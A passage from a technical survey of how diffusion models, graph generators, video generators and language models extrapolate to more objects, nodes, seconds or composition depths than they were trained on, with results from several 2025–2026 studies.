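| Not factorized, well covered | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Not factorized, sparse data | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

In the factorized case with sparse data, exact scores give a distance of about 0.11 and learned scores give 0.39, so most of the error comes from the network. Correction raises the distance to 1.18 with 4 particles, 1.97 with 16 and 2.82 with 256. With exact scores every weight would stay the same, so any differences between weights come from the network's mistakes. Resampling selects the particles whose weights these mistakes raise most, and a larger group contains more extreme cases. The distance rose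 even though the programs limited how much a weight could change at each step, which usually reduces this effect.

The targets have different widths, which exaggerates the difference between the top two rows. Dividing by the target's standard deviation gives 0.07 for the well-covered case and 0.12 for the sparse one. Exact scores give 0.035 in both cases. Without correction, sparse data made the result less than twice as bad. The collapse to 0.89 on the same scale came from the correction.

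When the concepts are not factorized, the correction works if the scores are exact, reducing the distance from 0.64 to 0.08 in the sparse case. A moderate amount of correction can also help with learned scores. In a test with mixtures of Gaussians and sparse data, 16 particles reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17, but 256 particles raised it to 2.67. In the factorized sparse case without correction, more training data also reduced the distance, from 0.97 with 100 training points to 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000.

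These results come from a single network trained on all the distributions. When each distribution had its own network, the uncorrected distance in the factorized sparse case was 0.76 instead of 0.39, although the separate networks learned their own distributions as well as the shared network did. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that sharing weights makes the scores more consistent with each other. Separate networks did better only in the sparse mixture test.

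The nine-object experiment may involve the same problem. A model trained on single objects has to compute a score for noisy images that contain eight others, and its training included no such images. Crowding therefore adds shadows and overlaps and also makes the learned scores less reliable. The sample images cannot show how much each effect contributes. In the cluttered setting, the models have at least trained on scenes with several objects.

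### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

Soiffer and colleagues also tried the method on images of rooms that were empty or contained a couch, a second object, or both. The second object was either a framed painting, which hangs on the wall and rarely overlaps the couch, or a coffee table, which shares the floor with the couch. They used another image generator to make 2,000 pictures of each kind, then trained a diffusion model on different mixtures of them.

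When rooms with both objects were common in training, plain score addition usually produced a couch and a painting but occasionally omitted one. Correction with sixteen particles fixed this. For the couch and coffee table, plain addition often omitted or distorted an object, and the correction again produced both. When only about 2 per cent of the training images for each condition showed both objects, couches and paintings often appeared alone, and correction increased the distortion. Couches and coffee tables never appeared together, and the distortion was severe.

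The missing objects in the sparse setting are weaker evidence of errors in the scores than they seem. The background mixture was 95 per cent empty rooms, with the rest divided equally among the other three kinds. The concept mixtures were skewed in the same way towards rooms with only a couch or only the second object. With these proportions, the formula gives rooms with both objects a relative weight of 0.017 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017, and each kind of room with only one object a weight of 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95. A perfect sampler would therefore show both objects in about 1 per cent of images, although the paper describes the target as almost entirely rooms with both. The distorted furniture is better evidence, because no exact combination of the training images would contain it.

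### Proposed remedies

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that, in some settings of this kind, no change to the sampling procedure alone can efficiently produce the right outputs. They limit the claim to "vanilla" diffusion models, which are trained with the standard objective and have no components designed for composition. Their experiments cover only the formula with a background, and their theory covers only simple distributions such as Gaussians. They expect more from changes to training, such as teaching models to represent each object separately or to learn a compressed or causal description of the data, and additional training to improve the scores where data are sparse.

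*Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called SEDGE. A specification is a property the user requests, such as "peacock" or "eating ice cream", and a feature is a property of the image, such as a beak. Most generators treat the specifications as the cause of the features, so if no training image shows a peacock eating ice cream, they have no data on how the beak should look when both apply. SEDGE instead treats the features as determining whether each specification holds. Given the beak, whether the animal is eating ice cream does not depend on whether it is a peacock or a chicken, so a model can learn each specification from images where the other is absent.

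If two specifications share no features, the training data determine the distribution for the new combination, much as with factorized conditionals. If they share a feature F, its distribution under both specifications is proportional to

p(F | specification 1) · p(F | specification 2) / p(F)

This has the same form as the Bayes composition. All three terms describe the whole population, including the combinations missing from training, so the data do not determine the answer. One can still construct valid individual examples if some value of F occurs with each specification. Approximating the whole distribution requires assuming that the missing combinations are rare in the population. That assumption is reasonable for peacocks eating ice cream, but less so for a user who regularly needs scenes larger than those in the training set.

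SEDGE trains a predictor that links each specification to as few features as possible, and uses it to guide a diffusion model towards features that satisfy all the specifications at once. On artificial data, removing the assumption that specifications are independent given the features raised the MMD from 0.047 to 0.069, while removing the preference for few links made almost no difference. GPT-4o, a language model, rated how well generated images aligned with 75 prompts for combinations absent from the training data. SEDGE scored 53.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 for SANA, the image generator it builds on, and 50.0 for another method based on separate concepts. With so few prompts, these differences could be due to chance, and the test covers new combinations but not larger numbers of parts. Zhang and colleagues add that the framework can fail where its structural assumptions do not hold,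 and that its behaviour with limited training data is not well understood.

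## Single models asked for more objects, nodes or seconds than they were trained on

Most generators in use are single networks, with no external formula that adds separate concepts together. A user requests nine objects the same way as three, and the result depends on the rule the network learned in training. Bradley designed an experiment to test when that rule still works for larger scenes.

### Three ways to state the positions

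Every version used the same CLEVR images and the same network, a diffusion model with 124 million weights. Only the form of the condition changed:

- The full grid marks the position of every object on the 16 by 16 grid.
- The single-mark grid marks one object, chosen at random, and leaves the others unmarked.
- The list gives the coordinates of every object, each in a randomly chosen one of ten slots.

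The table shows K_max, the largest number of positions at which each model still passes. The bottom two rows are for a modified network, described below.

| Condition | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Single-mark grid | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Single-mark grid, local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List, local network | not tested | 9 | not tested |

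The full-grid model trained on scenes of up to three objects drew exactly seven in 79 per cent of images when the grid marked seven positions, and six in another 20 per cent. The list model trained on the same scenes could not draw more than three, while the list model trained on up to five objects reached six.

The single-mark model did worse than its training range would suggest, but its training grids never had more than one mark, so even two marks were new. With two marks, it drew one object in 33 per cent of images, two in 38 per cent and three in 29 per cent. Training scenes had one, two or three objects equally often, so the second mark apparently had little effect on the count.

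The full-grid model's K_max rose with the number of objects in its training scenes, from 1 after training on single objects to 5 after training on one or two and 7 after training on one to three. Bradley suggests that a model trained on up to three objects may learn to draw small clusters and combine them, so that it could draw twelve objects as four clusters of three. No experiment has tested this idea.

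### Local conditional scores

Bradley's explanation concerns the score, which sets the direction in which each pixel moves during denoising. A local conditional score is one whose value at each pixel depends on only some of the other pixels and only some of the conditions. In a CLEVR scene, these would be the surrounding pixels and any mark close by. The score at pixel i is then

∂/∂xᵢ log p(x_N | c_L)

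where N is the set of pixels that matter for pixel i, and L is the set of conditions that matter for it.

The theory connects this property to a special case of projective composition. Divide the pixels into separate groups, M₁, M₂ and so on, one for each possible mark, plus a background group. The distribution is compositional in the required sense if, for any set of active marks,

p(x | c₁, …, c_k) = p(all other pixels | no marks) · p(M₁ | c₁) ⋯ p(M_k | c_k)

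This is the product that score addition gives for factorized conditionals, but here a single network has to learn it.

Bradley proves that a distribution has this structure if and only if the score at each pixel in a group depends only on that group and its mark. In one direction, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to a pixel in M₁ removes every term except the one for M₁. As before, this holds at every noise level. In the other direction, if the score at a pixel in M₁ does not change with any pixel in M₂, the mixed second derivative of log p with respect to a pixel from each group is zero. If this is true for all such pairs, log p is a sum of separate functions of the groups, so p is a product.

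A network that has learned such a score can extrapolate because a ninth mark in a far corner does not change the calculation at the other eight positions. Real CLEVR scenes fit this structure only approximately because of shadows and overlaps, but a further proof shows that the approximation improves as the noise increases. This would help if denoising determines the number and positions of the objects early, while the noise is still high.

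To check whether trained networks behave this way, Bradley gave each model four marks and measured two kinds of dependence. Pixel dependence is how much the network's estimate at one pixel changes with a tiny change in each input pixel. Condition dependence is how much the estimate at each marked position changes when one mark is removed. The locality score is the share of the total change from removing marks that occurs at the removed mark's own position. It is 1 if each mark affects only its own position and 0.25 if all four affect every marked position equally.

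At high noise, the full-grid model depended on nearby pixels and on the nearest mark. The single-mark model also depended on nearby pixels, but its estimate near a mark depended either on none of the marks or on several distant ones. The list model depended on distant pixels too. At low noise, all three depended little on the marks and refined local detail. Among seven models, each measured at three stages of training, those with higher locality scores could draw more objects beyond their training range.

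### Building locality into the network

To test whether locality causes extrapolation or only correlates with it across the seven models, Bradley also changed the network. The new version divides the image into 16 by 16 cells and denoises each cell separately, using only the surrounding block of 5 by 5 cells, the marks inside that block and the block's location in the image. With the same images and single-mark grids as before, K_max rose from 2 to 9. Enlarging the blocks to cover the whole image brought the failure back, so the improvement came from restricting the input, not from denoising each cell separately. Switching to the local network also raised the list model's K_max from 3 to 9. After training on single objects only, the local network could draw five, though some of them merged.

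Both scores of 9 make the images seem better than they were. Given nine marks, the local network trained on single-mark grids drew exactly nine objects in 34 per cent of images and ten in 31 per cent. The automatic classifier counts objects anywhere in the scene, and this network's training images contained unmarked objects, so some of the objects it counted may not have been at marked positions. The local list network drew nine or more objects in only 43 per cent of images, short of the 50 per cent the rule requires. It also often misplaced objects, even with three or fewer.

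The intervention shows that restricting the input can turn a failing model into one that extrapolates, at least in these scenes. The evidence that the full-grid model succeeded for the same reason is still only correlational. The exact theorem does not cover the new network, because the theorem requires separate groups and the network's blocks overlap. The change also relies on the experimenter knowing beforehand that CLEVR objects hardly interact.

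Nearby marks also cannot explain every success. Bradley trained another model on scenes of up to five objects, conditioned only on the objects' colours, and it could draw seven colours. The pass mark was 25 per cent, and each test used only 64 images, counted by hand. A requested colour has no location, so any independence between colours would have to be in the network's internal features.

### Graphs that grow by local expansion

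Bergmeister and colleagues built a similar restriction into their graph generator, which starts from a single node and works in rounds. In the version based on pairs, each round splits some nodes in two. It joins the two halves to each other and to all the nodes that came from their old neighbours, and a diffusion model then selects which of these candidate edges to keep. To create training data, the researchers run the process backwards, merging neighbouring nodes of a real graph until only one remains.

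This greatly reduces the number of decisions. When a tree doubles from 72 to 144 nodes, each of its original 71 edges gives four candidates and each divided node gives one more, for a total of 356, not counting any the method adds at random. A generator that considers every pair of nodes makes 10,296 decisions. For a tree that doubles to 64 nodes, the numbers are 156 and 2,016. From 64 to 144 nodes, the candidates grow by a factor of 2.3 and the pairs by a factor of 5.1.

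In the extrapolation test, the training graphs had 32 to 64 nodes and the generated graphs had up to 144. For the interpolation test, the researchers trained on graphs with 32 to 64 or 128 to 160 nodes, leaving out the sizes in between. In both tests, they generated 40 graphs of each size and recorded the share that were valid and the share that differed from the others in the sample.

Only the expansion method worked reliably in both tests and for both kinds of graph. GRAN (which adds nodes in blocks), DiGress (which runs diffusion on the whole graph) and a version of the new method without expansion all failed. Bergmeister and colleagues point out that these three methods generally fail on large graphs, so the test does not show whether they cannot extrapolate or cannot generate graphs of that size. The wider of the two training sets covers graphs with 144 nodes, so it also serves as a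 control for size.

A separate test at 64 nodes, the same size as in training, helps to interpret the failures. GRAN produced no valid trees, so its failure on larger trees is not evidence that it extrapolates poorly. 97.5 per cent of its planar graphs were valid, but only 2.5 per cent were absent from the training set. Copying gives high validity at familiar sizes but cannot produce a graph larger than any in the training set. DiGress is a fairer comparison, since 77.5 per cent of its planar graphs and 90 per cent of its trees at 64 nodes were valid, and all of them were new.

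### Number words in text-to-image systems

People usually tell an image generator how many objects they want without saying where to put them. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, studied this case by training diffusion models from scratch on rendered scenes of one to ten spheres, supplying only the count. They encoded the count as ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the models could not be asked for eleven spheres.

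Counting was difficult even within this range. Models trained on 2,000 images were almost perfect because they reproduced those images. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn the general rule, and recovered with 100,000. With 10,000 images, accuracy peaked early in training and then declined, starting with the largest counts, even though the training loss kept falling. Keeping each sphere within its own region of the picture improved accuracy at every dataset size.

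Jeong and colleagues also withheld some pairs of colour and count from training. Accuracy on these pairs fell as more were withheld. When they withheld half the pairs, the count was typically off by one, which suggests that the models had partly learned the number.

Large commercial and open systems take the number as a word, so a user can ask for any number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested five open models with prompts such as "a photo of twelve cribs", and people who did not know the request counted the objects in 3,088 of the images. For each type of object, the researchers kept the starting noise fixed and changed only the number. They then calculated how often the larger request gave more objects across all pairs of images with different counts. A result of 50 per cent means the number has no consistent effect.

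| Model | Larger request gives more, 2–8 | Larger request gives more, 12–25 | Exact count, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated rough estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

The rough estimator multiplies the requested number by a random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.30 to 0.45, so it usually misses the exact count. It is exactly right about as rarely as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, even though its counts rise with the number requested and the diffusion model's hardly do. Average relative error can be even more misleading, because a model that always draws sixteen objects has an error of 0.27, lower than the 0.38 of the estimator's looser version. The comparison between models is less certain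 than it looks in the table, because people counted only 16 types of object per model. The 95 per cent interval for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in the 12–25 range runs from 43 to 69 per cent.

When the number of objects requested from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was large, changing it kept the layout but changed the count about as much as a new random seed would. Yue and Vance then supplied the count themselves by making a grid of the requested number of objects, adding noise to it and letting the model finish the denoising. People found the right number in 59 per cent of these images, compared with 4 per cent when the number was only in the prompt. The model could therefore draw large groups, but a number in the prompt rarely produced the right count.

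Further training on 1,653 of the model's own images, each labelled with its true object count of 12 to 30, did not fix the problem. When people counted the objects, the model still did not draw more of them for larger requests in that range. The researchers tried only one training recipe, so another might work.

These results do not strictly measure extrapolation, because the systems' training data are not public and the counts they contain are unknown. Guessing what is new to a model is also unreliable. Bradley searched the captions of 50 million Flickr images used to train another generator and found one describing a mural of a cat eating sushi, which one might have expected to be absent. No caption described a cow jumping over a candlestick, but the generator still produced some plausible pictures of that scene.

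The same uncertainty applies to tests that add more kinds of requirement. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) used prompts from ConceptMix, a benchmark that combines one to seven concepts such as objects, colours, textures and styles. An image passes only if a judging model finds every concept in it. From one concept to seven, the pass rate fell from 92.8 to 49.6 per cent for Qwen-Image, from 93.8 to 55.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and from 94.2 to 51.3 for GPT-Image-1. Each image judged was the best of 16, or of 12 for Gemini and GPT-Image-1, as chosen by a weaker model.

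Compounding alone predicts some decline. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) divides the joint success rate by the product of the separate success rates, so a ratio of 1 means the requirements do not interfere with one another. If every concept in the ConceptMix prompts succeeded at the one-concept rate, the expected results for seven concepts would be 59, 64 and 66 per cent, and the ratios would be 0.84, 0.87 and 0.78. Compounding would then explain most of the decline. This is a rough estimate because concepts differ in difficulty and choosing the best of many images distorts both rates.

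Jaiswal and colleagues got better results by using some of the attempts to correct an existing image instead of generating a new one. A language model that can read images compares the picture with the prompt and proposes an edit, which an image editor makes. Each edit has to correct the image for only part of the prompt. With the same total number of images and edits, Qwen-Image's pass rate on prompts with seven concepts rose from 49.6 to 66.5 per cent.

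### A minute of video from five-second clips

Many video generators produce clips of a fixed length, often about five seconds. To make longer videos, developers adapt them to generate a few frames at a time, conditioning each group on the ones before. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) adapted a generator this way using five-second clips and ran it for 50 seconds on 128 prompts. Its memory holds only a fixed number of recent frames, so its input does not keep growing, but the picture still deteriorated within seconds. In one example, the colours became too strong and a glass that was being filled disappeared.

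They measured drift as the image-quality score of the first 20 per cent of frames minus the score of the whole video. The adapted model's drift was 11.3 points, which corresponds to a difference of about 14 points between the first fifth and the rest, because the whole video includes its own beginning. A video that is poor throughout, or barely moves, also has drift near zero, so the researchers report quality and motion separately. *HiAR* (2026), which trains on five-second clips and generates 20 seconds, measures quality in each of five segments per video, which can show when the decline begins.

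The model trained on correct earlier steps but has to continue from its own imperfect ones, as in a running sum. To isolate the effect, Wang and colleagues gave the model the same noisy frames twice, once with a clean history and once with a generated one. About 95 per cent of the difference between the two predictions did not depend on the random noise, so most of the error was predictable. They trained a small correction, with 0.4 per cent as many weights as the model, to cancel it. Using only clips the model had generated, the correction reduced the drift to 1.65. Adding 40 real clips brought it to −0.16.

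*LongForcing* (2026) instead trains on longer clips. In the usual procedure, a teacher model evaluates short clips generated by a faster student model, and the student learns from the result. For one model, the researchers lengthened these clips from 81 to 321 frames, or from about 5 to 20 seconds at 16 frames per second. The model's score for following a user's movement commands in 60-second videos rose by 23.9 points. Part of this gain comes from the wider training range, since a minute is twelve times the old clip length but only three times the new one. The researchers also show samples from videos of up to 24 hours, but they don't report scores for them.

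### Common features of the successful models

The successful models reached very different multiples of their training size, but the criteria differ too much for a ranking:

| Generator | Largest size in training | Largest successful size | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, full grid | 3 objects | 7 objects | right count in at least half the images |
| Scenes, local network | 3 objects | 9 objects | same rule, with the reservations above |
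| Graphs, local expansion | 64 nodes | 144 nodes, the largest tested | mostly valid and different graphs |
| Video with correction | 5 seconds | 50 seconds, the only length in the main test | almost no loss of image quality |

The video model's tenfold extrapolation in length is the least demanding, because the scene only has to keep looking good, whereas a single wrong edge makes a tree invalid.

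In all four cases, a larger output requires more decisions of the kind the model made in training, each based on a limited part of the output. The user also sets the size directly, by marking a grid, giving a number of nodes or choosing the length of the run. None of these generators has to turn a number word into a set of objects, the step at which the text-to-image models failed.

Correct local decisions do not guarantee a correct whole. *LongForcing* proves that two kinds of video can match perfectly in every short window and still have no complete video in common. In the parity task, for example, each video has three frames, and a lamp is on or off in each frame. One collection contains the videos in which the lamp is on in an even number of frames, and the other contains those with an odd number, with all videos in a collection equally likely. In both collections, any two neighbouring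 frames look like independent fair coin tosses, so a test of two-frame windows cannot distinguish them.

The graph generator avoids this problem for trees by fixing the overall structure while the graph is still small. A round of expansion turns a tree into another tree as long as it keeps the edge inside each divided node and exactly one edge between each pair of neighbouring groups. Both conditions can be checked locally. A generator that places distant objects in a scene without such a plan has no similar guarantee for properties of the whole picture, such as the total number of objects.

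## Language models trained on short problems and tested on long ones

Bradley made all the training scenes and so knows that none had more than three objects. Experimenters who use large language models rarely have this certainty, because the models are first trained on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), which most developers do not publish. That text probably includes sums, puzzles and computer programs of many lengths. If an experimenter then trains the model further on two-step problems and tests it on four-step ones, the test problems are longer than any in the added data, but pretraining may have included problems that long. For a pretrained model, the training range can therefore only mean the range of the added data.

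Researchers try to limit the influence of pretraining by using parts that are new to the model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 but replaced each number with a symbol such as e7, reshuffling which symbol stood for which number in every problem. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, chose a small programming language for coloured grids, in which their starting model had no ability. The cleanest solution is to pretrain the model oneself, as in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, where a transformer learns from chains of symbol replacements whose distribution is fully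 known.

Using new functions doesn't guarantee that composing them is new to the model. Ordinary code is full of nested calls such as f(g(h(x))), so a model may already be able to evaluate them from the inside out and need to learn only what the new functions do. Further training would then bring out an ability it had already acquired from examples of unknown depth.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

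Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and makes the ones that earn a reward more probable. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and R(x, y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two methods maximise

- supervised fine-tuning: Σ log π(y | x), over the example pairs;
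- reinforcement learning: Σ E[R(x, y)], over the problems, with y drawn from the model.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the final answer, so nobody has to write out a solution. But it can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. If every answer to a problem is wrong, they all earn a reward of 0, and the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

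Rejection fine-tuning lies between the two. The model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as if they were supervised examples.

### Gains beyond the trained depth

Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, it learned each function separately. Given a function's definition, the model wrote out worked predictions, then trained on the correct ones with the definition removed, so it had to remember what a function such as func_16 does. In the second stage, it trained on compositions of one group of functions and was tested on compositions of another. The table shows the results for three versions of the second stage. Depth is the number of nested functions.

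| Second stage | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on depth 2 | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on depth 2 | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy at depth 4 also rose, from 1 to about 15 per cent. These gains are large relative to the low starting point, but the model did much worse beyond its training range than compounding errors alone would predict. If it had kept the per-function success rate implied by 64 per cent at depth 2, it would have solved 51 per cent of problems at depth 3 and 41 per cent at depth 4. Some of the shortfall may come from longer strings, since one function puts brackets around every letter, which triples the length of the next function's input. The experiment did not include a model trained at depth 3, which would have helped to measure this effect.

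The kinds of mistakes also changed. Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the answers at depth 3. More than half of the answers from the model trained on single functions ignored the composition and dealt with only one function. After reinforcement learning at depth 2, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

The same model could use its new skill on Countdown puzzles, which it had not practised in the second stage. Practice at composing string functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17 to 35 per cent, provided it had already learned the puzzle's basic arithmetic.

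Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used the same kind of string task but added different ways of wiring the functions together, such as sending the first function's output to both the second and the third. Their models trained at depth 3, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, and were tested at depths 1 to 8. On average across these depths, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen compositions by about 40 points over supervised training alone. In a separate comparison at depth 4, the model scored 4.8 per cent after supervised training, 14.8 per cent after further reinforcement learning on single functions, and 42.6 per cent after the same number of steps on depth-3 compositions. The last two figures are the most informative because the amount of training cannot explain the difference between them.

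*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar gain on problems made by joining existing ones so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Adding pairs to the training data raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. The smaller model solved 40 per cent of the chains without training on pairs, so it was not limited to single problems to begin with.

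### Why practice on single steps is not enough

Reinforcement learning on single functions helped little in both string experiments. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, found a similar result: models often scored above 69 per cent on two skills trained separately but still failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this at greater lengths, training models on arrays, search trees and other data structures at lengths of 5 to 10 and testing them at lengths of up to 30. Models that practised whole sequences of insertions and deletions improved on both long sequences and single operations, while those that practised only single operations gained little on long sequences.

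He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the failure rate:

failure rate on long tasks ≤ C × error rate on single steps

For each situation that can arise, the expected number of times it occurs in a correct run of the long task is divided by its share of the single-step training examples. C is the largest of these ratios. If the situations in a ten-step task are distributed exactly as in training, C is 10, and an error rate of 1 per cent gives a failure rate of at most 10 per cent. But if one situation occurs once in every long task and makes up only one in 1,000 training examples, C is at least 1,000. A model that always gets that situation wrong, and no others, has an error rate of only 0.1 per cent on single steps but fails every long task.

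Some situations never occur in single-step training. In one task, building a segment tree, the model works on several branches and then merges their results. All the models were almost perfect on the task's single steps, but those trained only on single steps fell to nearly zero on the whole task as it grew longer. Even the models trained on whole trees got much worse with length.

### Experiments with small gains or none

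Yu and colleagues defined depth as the number of historical facts that a question requires combining. Reinforcement learning on depths 2 and 4 reduced the failure rate at depth 4 from 69.8 to 24.5 per cent. The failure rate fell less at greater depths, from 78.9 to 59.5 per cent at depth 6 and from 81.1 to 74.2 per cent at depth 8. Depth 8 had at most 37 usable questions, so the drop there may be due to chance.

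Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on two kinds of problem. In half the problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting value. In the other half, it had to find the starting value from the result. A worked solution could go forwards through the operations or backwards, undoing them one by one. The researchers first trained the model on worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. The table shows its accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

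| Worked solutions | Supervised only | Then reinforcement learning, 2–5 steps | Then reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both kinds | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Only the middle results test extrapolation in reinforcement learning, because the last column comes from practice at the test length. With one kind of solution, practice on short problems made the model slightly worse at long ones. With both kinds, practice helped, mainly because the model learned which kind suited which question. It had already seen both kinds, and its accuracy on finding the starting value stayed at about a third.

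In a second experiment, each problem joined several short ones, with the answer to one part used in the next. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy rose substantially if the supervised training examples had included two-part problems. Otherwise it didn't rise at all, even though the model could do each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

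Among these studies, Ma and Anand's found the least extrapolation to longer problems. Their model is given three pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and writes a program that performs it. A program's depth is the number of operations nested in it. After reinforcement learning, a model trained only on single operations solved at most 1 per cent of two-operation tasks, even when only one of 64 attempts had to be correct. When the supervised data also contained 100 two-operation examples, the figure was 20.4 per cent before reinforcement learning and about 2 percentage points higher afterwards. Reinforcement learning produced no detectable gain at depth 3 or 4 from any starting model.

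They also show that a label such as "depth 2" can be wrong. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as turning it by 180 degrees, which is one operation in their language. When all 100 examples could be replaced by shallower programs in this way, the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of new two-operation tasks, compared with 18.3 per cent when the examples needed two operations. The effective training range then ended at depth 1, even though the examples were labelled depth 2. Pruthi and colleagues warn of the converse problem, that a new sequence can compute a familiar function.

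### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when the designs are set side by side.

| Task | Composed examples before reinforcement learning | Sizes in reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions, learned singly | none added, but some depth-2 problems already solvable | 2 | depth 3: from 5% to about 30% |
| String functions, worked solutions | depth 3 | 3 | depth 4: from 5% to 43% |
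| Historical facts | none added | 2 and 4 | depth 6: from 21% to 41%; depth 8: from 19% to 26% |
| Joined arithmetic problems | none | 3–5 parts | no gain at 3–5 parts |
| Grid programs | none | 1–5 | at most 1% at depth 2 |

In the two failures at the bottom, reinforcement learning included problems of the size tested and the model still did not learn to solve them, so these are not failures to extrapolate. The models probably failed because they received too few rewards. Ma and Anand's starting model made 512 attempts at each of 500 two-operation tasks, and none of these 256,000 programs was correct. By contrast, the starting model of Yuan and colleagues solved many depth-2 problems when given enough attempts. If a model writes eight answers to each problem and each is right with probability 0.05, about a third of the groups contain a correct answer to learn from. With a probability of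 0.0001, fewer than one group in a thousand does. Kong and colleagues' theory also requires that the model sometimes produce the useful step by itself, and that answers containing this step succeed more often than answers without it.

The studies that test greater depths report more similar results than their conclusions suggest. Yuan and colleagues found gains of about 25 points one level beyond the training range, 14 points two levels beyond and 4 points three levels beyond. Yu and colleagues found gains of 20 points and then 7. In both studies, training on shallow compositions helped at the next depth and the benefit shrank quickly, but one paper emphasizes the gain and the other its decline. In the Countdown experiment, the benefit of reinforcement learning also carried over to puzzles with more numbers than in training, although Park and colleagues found that some tree shapes stayed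 fragile.

The amount of reasoning that a model is allowed to write also differs. Yu and colleagues asked for one to four sentences before the answer, which is little room to rank eight events by date. When they let one model reason at length, its failure rates at depths 4, 6 and 8 were 29, 19 and 23 per cent, whereas without long reasoning they had risen from 57 to 92 per cent. Each figure is based on only a handful of questions, but most of the increase in failures with depth seems to come from having to fit more steps into the same few sentences.

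A model that writes out each step can extrapolate without reinforcement learning. In the arithmetic experiment, the model trained on forward solutions alone solved 97 per cent of the six-to-nine-step problems that asked for a result. It wrote down each intermediate value, so the ninth step was no different from the third. This goes against a general rule that supervised training only imitates, although supervised training did worse in other tasks. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on correct, program-generated solutions did well up to length 10 and then declined sharply, while models trained with reinforcement learning held up better. Yu and colleagues found that training on written reasoning raised the failure rate at depth 4 from the untrained model's 69.8 per cent to 76.9 per cent.

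Yuan and colleagues needed no composed examples before reinforcement learning, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues did. Two differences may explain this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning on three-part problems instead of the two-part problems that would have matched the first design most closely, and a model that had never joined two parts may have earned almost no rewards. Their model is also much smaller. Ma and Anand offer another explanation, that pretraining had already prepared the Llama model for nested functions but could not have prepared theirs for grid programs. In that case, the string experiment would show reinforcement learning bringing out an old skill. The experiment with known pretraining data supports the opposite view, since reinforcement learning there solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. However,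 that model had been pretrained on chains, not on single replacements.

Researchers often test whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes existing solutions more frequent by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model's lead over the original should shrink as k grows. In Ma and Anand's study the lead did shrink, and by 512 attempts it had vanished. In the string experiment the lead at depth 5 grew, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. But a lead can also grow when training only makes a very rare solution more frequent. For example, if training raises the chance of success on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in 3,000, both models will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but their chances of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts are 1 and 29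 per cent.

### Splitting a long task into short calls

Many systems run a language model inside a harness, a program that chooses what text each call to the model receives and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The harness, as well as training, affects what the model can handle. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on short tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, measured in tokens of text to be processed. In one task, the model has to label many short questions and answer a question about the whole collection, with 32,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in the test. The longest test used 2 to 4 million tokens, after training on 32,000 to 64,000, but it also raised the number of hidden items from two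 to eight.

The bare model reads the whole text at once. They compared it with several harnesses, which keep the text in a file or a variable outside the model:

- In CodeAct, the model writes code that searches and processes the text.
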